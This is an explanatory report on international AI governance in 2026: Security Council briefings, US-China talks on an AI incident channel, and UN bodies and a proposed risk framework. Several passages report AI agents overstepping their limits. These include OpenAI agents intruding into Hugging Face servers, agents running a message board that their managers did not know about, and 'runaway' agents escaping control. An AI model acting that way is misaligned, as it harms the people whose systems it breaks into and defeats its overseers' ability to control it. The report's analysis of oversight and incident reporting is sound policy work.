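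Amodei made more specific proposals for the United States. In a June essay, he argued that outside testers should examine models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. In October, Anthropic submitted a draft law to American legislators. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes the threshold for blocking a launch as a risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

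### Delangue: open records and open models

Delangue spoke as the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. He wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents, and he suggested making companies share full agent traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, including the commands it ran, the responses it got and often its written reasoning. With the full trace, an outsider can see where an agent first exceeded its task and which safeguard failed, without relying on the company's summary.

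Publishing everything would be unwise, though, because a trace of a successful intrusion may contain passwords, private data and a working method of attack. Someone would have to remove these, or give the full trace only to vetted researchers and publish a shorter version. Companies would also resist, because competitors could learn from the traces how their agents work. States would therefore need to pass a law, say which incidents it covers and appoint someone to hold the records. Even so, the proposal may be the most useful new idea any of the four brought to the Council, since the Scientific Panel had to base its first brief largely on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

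Delangue disagreed with the other speakers about the main danger. According to Xinhua, he worried most about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" rather than its power alone. Attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries might get far ahead of everyone else. He wanted greater use of open-source AI, which anyone can download, run and modify, to spread both abilities and control. His staff had needed an open model to analyse the July attack.

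He also argued that describing AI systems as if they were people and borrowing images from science fiction increases public fear, and should not drive decisions. Barrot, the meeting's chair, used such an image when comparing the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to ABC News.

### Where the four differed

The table compares the four speakers on five points and includes what Altman and Amodei had published elsewhere in 2026. Only Delangue argued about open models, so the last row shows what the other three speakers' proposals would imply for such models.

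| | Bengio | Altman | Amodei | Delangue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to prevent | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | Loss of human control | Misuse, especially for biological weapons, and loss of control | Unequal access to powerful AI |
| Who tests | The licensing authority, or testers it trusts | Independent testers using common standards | Outside testers, with states able to verify | Outsiders who study agent traces |
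| Who sees the results | Countries that share incident reports | Governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts | States; Anthropic also publishes risk reports | The global community |
| Permission before release | Yes, a licence | Strong evidence before building | No, but the US government could block a launch | No, disclosure instead |
| Openly released models | Would need a licence too | Would need the same evidence | Would face the same tests | Wider use |

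A model that needs a licence stays unreleased until the authority approves it, so a regulator that is slow or short of staff delays the release. Under a power to block, the company can go ahead unless the authority acts in time. Amodei's version is therefore easier on developers and requires a more alert government.

The disagreement over open models is harder to resolve. Because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, a cautious authority would have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards, and might then refuse to license the most capable open models. This would reduce misuse, but it would also leave the few companies that sell access to their own models in control of the best AI, which is the concentration of power that Bengio had warned about. Delangue is right that defenders need good models too, but his argument is stronger for computer security, where defenders can use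 AI to repair weaknesses quickly, than for biology, where making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading a model.

### The companies' interest in the rules

Bengio told the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and Amodei's speech did include good news about Anthropic: Claude had discovered an enzyme system that might offer a new way to edit genes, which the company had announced the same day. Bengio answered this suspicion by saying that independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour. He is right about the summer's incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

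But the warnings can be true even if the companies gain from shaping the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Outside tests and licences cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so a strict system could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

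The companies gave their critics more to object to on 15 September 2026, when OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The laboratories had at first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can enforce its rules because American law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could discipline only the companies that chose to join, under rules they had written themselves.

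The companies have several replies. Altman told the Council that laboratories should not make the most important decisions alone. In his January essay, Amodei counted AI companies among the risks of AI, though he found it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one. In Anthropic's statement answering Sacks's charge, Amodei said that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that damaging them would make no sense. He promised to "stand up for the policies we believe are right".

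Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its statements. It has asked for a law that could stop its own products, and on 12 September it promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In October it gave six staff of the research group METR access much like an employee's. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*, it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its position has also hurt it politically. President Trump lashed out at the company while resisting calls for a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026) in *Push for AI regulation mounts*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still repeated the call for regulation in October, saying that Trump opposed it and China did not (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier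 AI*, 2026).

On balance, the objection is a better reason to distrust the details of the companies' proposals than to doubt that rules are necessary. Anthropic's draft law, for example, would let the government block a launch, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Its threshold also depends on an estimate of how much harm a model could do, and most of the people best placed to make that estimate work for the developers. A government without its own experts would have to trust the developers' estimates.

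### Whether DeepSeek and Moonshot spoke

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also supposed to take part. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic. The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) added that Moonshot had also been invited. In the Chinese press, Red Star News' headline, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), said that Chinese and US AI giants had been invited to attend. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited Chinese experts who saw the invitations as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role in global discussions.

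Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have briefed the Council. *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, gave Bloomberg's list of speakers, which had only the four names. A French official gave The Brussels Times the same four. After the meeting, Reuters mentioned executives from three companies, all American. Xinhua also named the same four speakers in both English and Chinese, and a Chinese state news agency is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that addressed the Council. No known report places DeepSeek or Moonshot at another UN event that week.

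It isn't clear what went wrong. The companies may have declined, or Reuters' sources may have described a plan that later changed. Both Chinese headlines say only that the firms were invited to attend, which could have meant just a seat in the chamber.

No Chinese developer spoke, so the Council did not hear whether any would accept the common standards that Altman and Amodei asked for. Those standards would be of limited use without Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot release models for anyone to download, so they had more at stake than OpenAI or Anthropic in what happens to open models. China's ambassador and Delangue both defended releasing models openly. Delangue's staff had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model, to investigate the break-in.

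## The United States and China: opposed on governance, agreed on an incident channel

Neither the Call's signatories nor the Security Council could achieve much without the United States and China. The two governments disagreed openly at the UN that week about whether countries should govern AI together, but by the end of the week they had agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents.

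### The American case against global rules

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Xinhua also quotes him as promising to "encourage it, not rein it in", though he said his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly. Speaking in the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also rejected global governance and argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

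Trump had been blunter elsewhere. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. That is hard to believe, since the people who held those fears included the heads of the main American AI companies.

His officials had made a more careful argument in June, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, criticised governments that want to control every layer of the technology within their own borders. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which means that a country is sovereign if it can "contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" by specialising and working with trusted partners. Christopher Landau, the deputy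 secretary of state, added that American companies, not the government, had built the most advanced technology. He dismissed what he called the myth of global AI governance at the UN or at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body China proposed in 2025.

There is a serious argument against a global AI treaty, and it is mostly about enforcement. Governments negotiate slowly and AI changes quickly, so a treaty might be out of date before it took effect. A country that complied would also have no reliable way of knowing whether its rival did, because a developer can train a model in private and nobody has yet shown that outsiders can verify limits on training. A global rule would therefore mainly restrain the countries that chose to follow it. The American government also regards its lead in AI as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the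 best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump's position rules out less than his language suggests. It excludes an international body with authority over American companies, but allows domestic rules, a direct deal with China and agreements among partners. More than 20 countries support one such agreement, the American initiative that Helberg presented in June. Trump could therefore reject a "globalist scheme" on Tuesday and agree to an incident channel on Friday without contradicting himself.

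It also suits American business. Any global limit on frontier AI would restrict American companies first, and a country that followed Helberg's advice would buy much of its AI from American suppliers. Macron wanted nearly the opposite, with every region having its own computing power and models. Helberg's advice may still be good for the many countries that could never afford to build everything themselves.

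Landau's argument is weakest where he appeals to the companies' competence. Companies know more about their models than governments do, but OpenAI's managers did not know about their own agents' message board in July. Innovation sovereignty also offers nothing to a country in Australia's position after the Medicare intrusion.

### The Chinese case for the UN and open models

By contrast, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that he wanted the UN to have a role in governing AI. He also defended open-source models and opposed blocs that force countries to take sides. Vice-President Han Zheng told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries should take a "people-centered approach" to AI.

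The case for this view is that an AI accident or a flood of AI-written propaganda can affect any country, and only the UN includes them all. Most countries have no frontier developer and no place in a group led by one. Open models also help these countries, because a ministry or university can run one without a foreign company's permission. If the world splits into rival technology blocs, a small country has to choose its rules and its suppliers at the same time, probably under pressure.

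China's support for "a UN role" does not commit it to opening its laboratories to anyone, because the phrase could mean anything from an annual conference to inspections. A UN process that works by consensus would leave Chinese developers free to continue as they are. China did not sign the Call, whose signatories wanted to explore an institution that could enable verification.

China's interests are as visible as America's. It has more friends in the General Assembly than it would have in any group the United States organised. When it objects to blocs, it is also objecting to partnerships such as Pax Silica and to American limits on the sale of advanced chips. Its open models also win users. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Wang Zhiyuan, reports that Chinese models were processing about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives software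 developers access to many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. OpenRouter is only one platform, and low prices may explain much of the change, but the shift suggests that giving models away has increased China's influence.

Open release also conflicts with Xi Jinping's statement to Trump in Washington that AI must always stay under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) takes its title from that phrase. Developers cannot recall a downloaded model, so China's government would have to explain how it means to keep open models under control, which gets harder as the models become more capable.

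In September, both governments were suspicious of the people raising the alarm about AI. Trump suspected a plot to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. It is unlikely that both were right. Each side was judging a claim about AI by which country would gain if people believed it, and both needed to stop doing this before they could discuss accidents.

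### How the two sides reached an agreement

They had begun to do so before Xi arrived. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, mostly to discuss trade. Afterwards Bessent announced that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI, and that the two sides had agreed to a formal channel including an emergency hotline. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that he hoped for a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents. By the time Trump spoke at the UN two days later, his Treasury secretary had negotiated the outline of a deal.

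Wang thinks a near-disaster explains the timing. CNN, citing four sources, reported on 18 September that an intelligence analyst in US special operations had used an AI chatbot earlier in the year to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

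Wang infers a connection from the order of the dates, and he admits that neither government has linked the two events. Negotiators seldom prepare eight hours of talks between such rivals in two days, so CNN's story is unlikely to have been the cause, though it may have added urgency.

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on the 24th, he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Stan summarises China's account of the talks, in which Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The other results included Chinese purchases of American coal, a plan for lower tariffs on some goods and two pandas for an American zoo.

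### The two texts compared

The White House published its version on 25 September and China's State Council followed a day later. The part on AI runs to three sentences in each. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both in English:

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| State of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
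| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

The most conspicuous difference is the name. The two texts most likely refer to the same thing, because Trump uses "superintelligence" as a substitute for "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. If the word had its usual meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover very few systems, if any. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". But the State Council's text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

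The difference between the American "by November" and the Chinese "in November" matters slightly more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Neither text gives a day, a place or the rank of the attendees.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, although the leaders were only then setting up the dialogue. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry had already said on 24 September that the first AI dialogue took place during that month's trade talks, which explains the wording, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. It was the first held as part of the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden. That meeting had no second round.

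The two texts are otherwise almost identical on AI, because the negotiators had left the difficult questions for later and there was little to disagree about. Governments that disagree about a deal usually describe it differently, each emphasising what it won.

### What the agreement leaves out

Neither text defines an incident, and the examples raised so far differ. Bessent talked about runaway agents and Xi about misuse, while in the cargo ship case an analyst trusted a false report. A definition written for agents that escape control would not cover that case. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether each may set its own threshold for giving a warning. China wanted the arrangement to be reciprocal so that the United States could not define the terms alone.

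The governments agreed to build a channel, but neither text shows that they agreed to report incidents through it. They would often have reasons to stay silent, since admitting that an agent has escaped would reveal to a rival something about what the agent can do and how poorly it was guarded. Governments have accepted a duty to report before. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, including its time, place and nature.

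The third gap is the lack of a named contact on each side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent leads on the American side, but when Wang wrote in September, no Chinese office had publicly taken responsibility for the channel. The AI talks are also part of the trade consultations, although Amodei had told the Security Council that these risks were too serious to leave to economic ministries. The trade negotiators already meet regularly, which is an advantage, but in an emergency Treasury officials would first have to find someone who understood the model.

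The agreement includes only the United States and China. The summer's two best-known intrusions involved an American developer and victims outside China, so probably neither would have prompted a message to Beijing. Australia would have learned nothing from the channel either way. The channel is much narrower than the shared reporting that Bengio and the Call's signatories wanted.

Chinese sources close to the talks have acknowledged most of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the negotiators had run short of time and planned to take up the details in November. Its article, which appears as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what they still had to decide:

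- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, and how soon
- what information the two sides should share
- what happens if one of them fails to report

The account also called for more countries to have a voice. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could start building trust and rules with China while the federal government moved more slowly. The state is home to many of the main American AI laboratories, which makes the idea more plausible, but it cannot speak for the United States in a security crisis.

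### Whether the November round took place

Bessent described the plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He spoke of the incident channel as unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the two countries "are establishing" it.

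Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he repeated that he opposed strong regulation. Xi called on both countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

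Bessent announced a more definite result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. How much further is unclear, because Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations, which would leave out a single drone choosing a target. The cargo ship affair also involved people throughout, and one analyst believed the chatbot while another did not. The rule would therefore be of little use unless the person involved had the time and authority to question the AI's output.

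It is uncertain whether officials held the separate round that both governments had promised. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes described the talks as yet to happen. Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri wrote in a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the next dialogue was set for November, without mentioning that it had happened. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a round or published results from one. Officials may have met quietly, or may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. The September round took place during trade talks, and China's commerce ministry announced it only four days later.

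Seven weeks after the summit, Bessent was still describing the channel as under construction, and there has been no public sign since then of an opening, a test message or an alert. A secret line is possible but would make little sense, because part of a hotline's value is that officials throughout both governments know it exists.

### Whether a narrow channel is a useful first step

Supporters of the agreement can point out that it requires little, and that the two governments need no inspectors to send a warning. Governments that disagree about the UN, chips and open models can still share an interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. The negotiators also protected the talks by keeping them narrow, since cooperation on incidents might never begin if it had to wait for the countries' other disputes to end. Greer said that American controls on chip exports were not on the agenda.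 China took part in the September talks even though three US agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies that month of "distillation", or training a model on the output of someone else's. Kratsios had made a similar charge in the spring in a memo about "industrial-scale" theft, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how a warning could help. For five days after the company announced the attack, the public did not know whose agents were responsible. If the agents had been inside a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have wondered for those five days whether the United States had attacked them. A prompt message from Washington would have given them a reason to wait before responding, even though it would not have proved that the intrusion was an accident.

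*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, calls in its full title for "a habit of talking". The institute has long promoted crisis communications, so its position is unsurprising, but the nuclear precedent supports it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Eight years later they agreed to notify each other at once of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Analysts cited in *Was AI the real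 breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) thought the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce.

Abiri agrees that the channel is a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, and he thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a partial step towards that discussion, but the comparison is voluntary, and according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

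Sceptics can also point to earlier channels. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The telephone line worked, but a government that feels wronged or embarrassed may prefer not to answer. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 also produced new channels, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was already calling their promise uncertain.

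An AI incident channel also faces a difficulty that the nuclear hotline did not, because a government usually knows where its warheads are but may not know that a company's agent has escaped. Washington can warn Beijing only about what American companies have discovered and reported. OpenAI did not record a June intrusion until August, and a direct line between the two capitals would not have sped that up. The channel therefore depends on the kind of domestic reporting rules that Trump's government has been reluctant to impose.

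Starting with warnings is sensible when neither side will accept inspection, so the supporters have the better argument about the kind of agreement this is. The sceptics have a stronger case about its present condition. The hotline of 1963 had equipment and operators within months, but in early December the AI channel still had no public definition of an incident and no named office at either end. Chip policy had moved faster. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced processors, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

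## The UN's own AI bodies and the proposed risk framework

The channel between the United States and China leaves out the other 191 UN members, but all of them have a say in the two bodies the General Assembly created with resolution 79/325, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. During the high-level week, António Guterres proposed adding a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop it within a year.

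### The Scientific Panel

The Panel has 40 members from all five UN regional groups. Guterres chose them after an open call, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

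The Panel publishes one report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In them, members may write that current tests miss dangerous behaviour, for example, but not that governments should license frontier models. Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing in September, which the Panel as a body could not have done.

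*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings, reports that the co-chairs deliberately made no recommendations because these would politicise the Panel's work. They had little choice under the resolution, but their reason is a good one, because a government that dislikes a recommendation can use it as an excuse to dismiss the findings too.

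The first annual report, which the Panel presented in July, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. It mainly argues that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. For example, the report estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, the capacity would double about two or three times between annual reports.

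The briefs partly make up for this. In August, Tanner and colleagues listed the planned subjects as the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The Panel can evidently change its plans quickly, since it published its brief on agents first, after the Hugging Face intrusion, and released another on helping countries build AI capacity on 22 November.

### The Global Dialogue and its first session

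The Dialogue is a meeting for all 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society groups. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' transcript of the first session, describes its task as discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons. When Guterres launched the Dialogue in 2025, UN News (2025) also listed sharing "significant AI incidents" among its purposes. A forum that meets once a year is badly suited to sharing incidents. The Medicare intrusion took place less than three weeks before the first session, and OpenAI had not yet recorded it.

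The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired that session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Six months of consultations had brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Delegates then discussed four themes: AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

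Much of the safety discussion was about "interoperability", which means making different countries' rules work together without making them identical. The facilitator compared it with the adapters that let a laptop work abroad. In *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' transcript of the discussion, two speakers who had tried to connect different sets of rules disagreed about how hard it is. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that a comparison of the G7's code for developers with the framework used in Southeast Asia had found far more in common than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said his firm had tried to use AI to match rules automatically and failed. He gave the example of "transparency", which in one international standard means that a model can be explained, but in the EU's AI Act means that the developer can produce logs and other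 evidence.

Both men may be right, because Iida was comparing two voluntary codes and Ahmed was trying to comply with detailed requirements. This suggests that governments will agree on principles fairly easily but struggle to agree on what a company has to show.

The session's most tangible result was an expanded online directory of the UN's own AI work. It lists 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 involve more than one body, and research products and software tools far outnumber training. The session did not produce a negotiated declaration, and the resolution had not asked for one. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the safety discussion, wanted the following in place by the next session: shared terms, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages.

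Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding 2024 agreement in which they first promised both bodies. Tanner and colleagues point out that this is the last session the Assembly has authorised. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, it will end before the three-year mandate of the Panel, which reports to it.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a laboratory, license a model or compel anyone to act. The Panel has to rely on published research and whatever companies disclose. A government can use the Dialogue to complain about an intrusion, but the Dialogue can't order the developer to explain it. The Assembly couldn't have given either body such powers, because its resolutions don't bind governments or companies.

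### The evidence on unequal participation

In Geneva, Bogantes Zamora said that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, have no real part in the main international talks on governing AI. She credited the number to the Panel's preliminary assessment but did not explain the method. The number almost certainly comes from a 2024 report by an advisory body that Guterres had appointed. Its members checked which countries had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

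The count therefore measures participation in a small sample of initiatives. Some of the seven came from the G7 and G20, which most countries cannot join, and the sample excluded regional work. In a presentation for a Caribbean task force on AI, Ramlal (2026) lists an African Union strategy, a Southeast Asian guide and an Arab League charter, among others. A country could take part in one of these and still be among the 118. The figure is also two years old. It is good evidence that groups of rich countries have left out most of the world, but weaker evidence that the 118 countries have no AI policy.

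Guterres gave a similar figure, saying that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true, because all UN members took part in adopting the Assembly's first resolutions on AI in 2024, so he probably meant dedicated international talks. The attendance is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, while Rebecca Finlay, the other co-chair of the safety discussion, spoke of 170 countries.

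The figures on computing power are more reliable. Bogantes Zamora said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Africa received 3% of global investment in data centres in 2024.

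These shares affect safety as well as wealth. Bogantes Zamora said that those who can afford to test models also decide which risks and languages to test, so "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." Many countries are also poorly prepared for accidents. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited a World Bank report that counts 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). A break-in by an AI agent at a ministry in one of the poorest countries might therefore go unnoticed.

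### What the risk framework would contain

Guterres had been moving towards his proposal since the Geneva session, where he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. In his speech to the Assembly in September he also called for independent oversight. The next day he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported.

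A baseline is a minimum that every developer would have to meet. Shared evaluation methods would let testers in Nairobi and London get comparable results for the same model. Independent oversight means someone other than the developer checks the baseline and the evaluations. By November Guterres had divided the framework into six parts. The table lists each part with the decisions governments would have to make and the closest existing equivalent.

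| Part of the framework | What governments would have to decide | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Which precautions every developer must take | The Paris Declaration's promise of ways to shut models down |
| Common approaches to testing | Which tests to run, and under what conditions | The network of government institutes that test AI |
| Safeguards and standards | How much risk is too much | The EU's AI Act and the G7's voluntary code |
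| Basic transparency | What developers must disclose, and to whom | The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Who may examine a model, and who appoints them | Outside evaluators whom companies admit by choice |
| Support for every country | Who pays for staff, training and computing power | The UN's scattered training programmes |

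Gill said the proposed framework would be "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. Its name resembles that of the AI Risk Management Framework, which an American government agency published in 2023. Companies use the American framework voluntarily because it gives them a ready-made way to organise their work. Governments without AI specialists could adopt a UN version for the same reason.

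This is also the main way the framework differs from the institution that the Call's signatories wanted to explore. An institution needs a founding agreement, a budget, staff and a director, and governments can argue for years about each. A framework is a text that national authorities apply themselves. It is quicker to make and easier for a sceptical government to accept. An institution would need a similar text anyway to set the standards it checks.

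But the part on oversight does not fit Gill's description very well. If national authorities are responsible for oversight, American and Chinese officials will oversee most frontier models, as they do now. If an international group is responsible, somebody must choose its members, pay them and get them access to the laboratories, and the framework starts to become an institution. Guterres has asked for oversight that is "independent and credible" but has not said who should provide it.

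It is also unclear who would negotiate the framework. Guterres addressed his request to the member states and, at the Security Council in November, pointed to the Panel and the Dialogue as places to do this work. But the Panel is not allowed to prescribe safeguards, and the Dialogue does not negotiate texts and has one session left. The Assembly would probably have to widen the Dialogue's mandate or set up separate talks. It could do either by majority vote. A year would be enough for a non-binding text, since governments took less than six months in 2024 to go from the first draft of the Global Digital Compact to its adoption.

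### The Bridgetown summit and shared computing power

Barbados and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had expected about 150 participants, but more than 250 took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. They came from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome.

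Guterres called there for "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within the next year (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He also said the summit was calling on member states to "begin discussions" on one. The second request is much easier to meet, because a government could do so by attending a single meeting. He gave more detail on incidents than before, asking for openness about near misses as well as serious cases.

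The September initiatives had grown by the time of the summit. Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call, up from 20 states at its launch. President Macron, speaking by video, said that 18 leaders of governments and 11 leaders of AI companies supported what he called the Paris Call for AI Security. This is apparently the Paris Declaration, which began with nine of each. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets.

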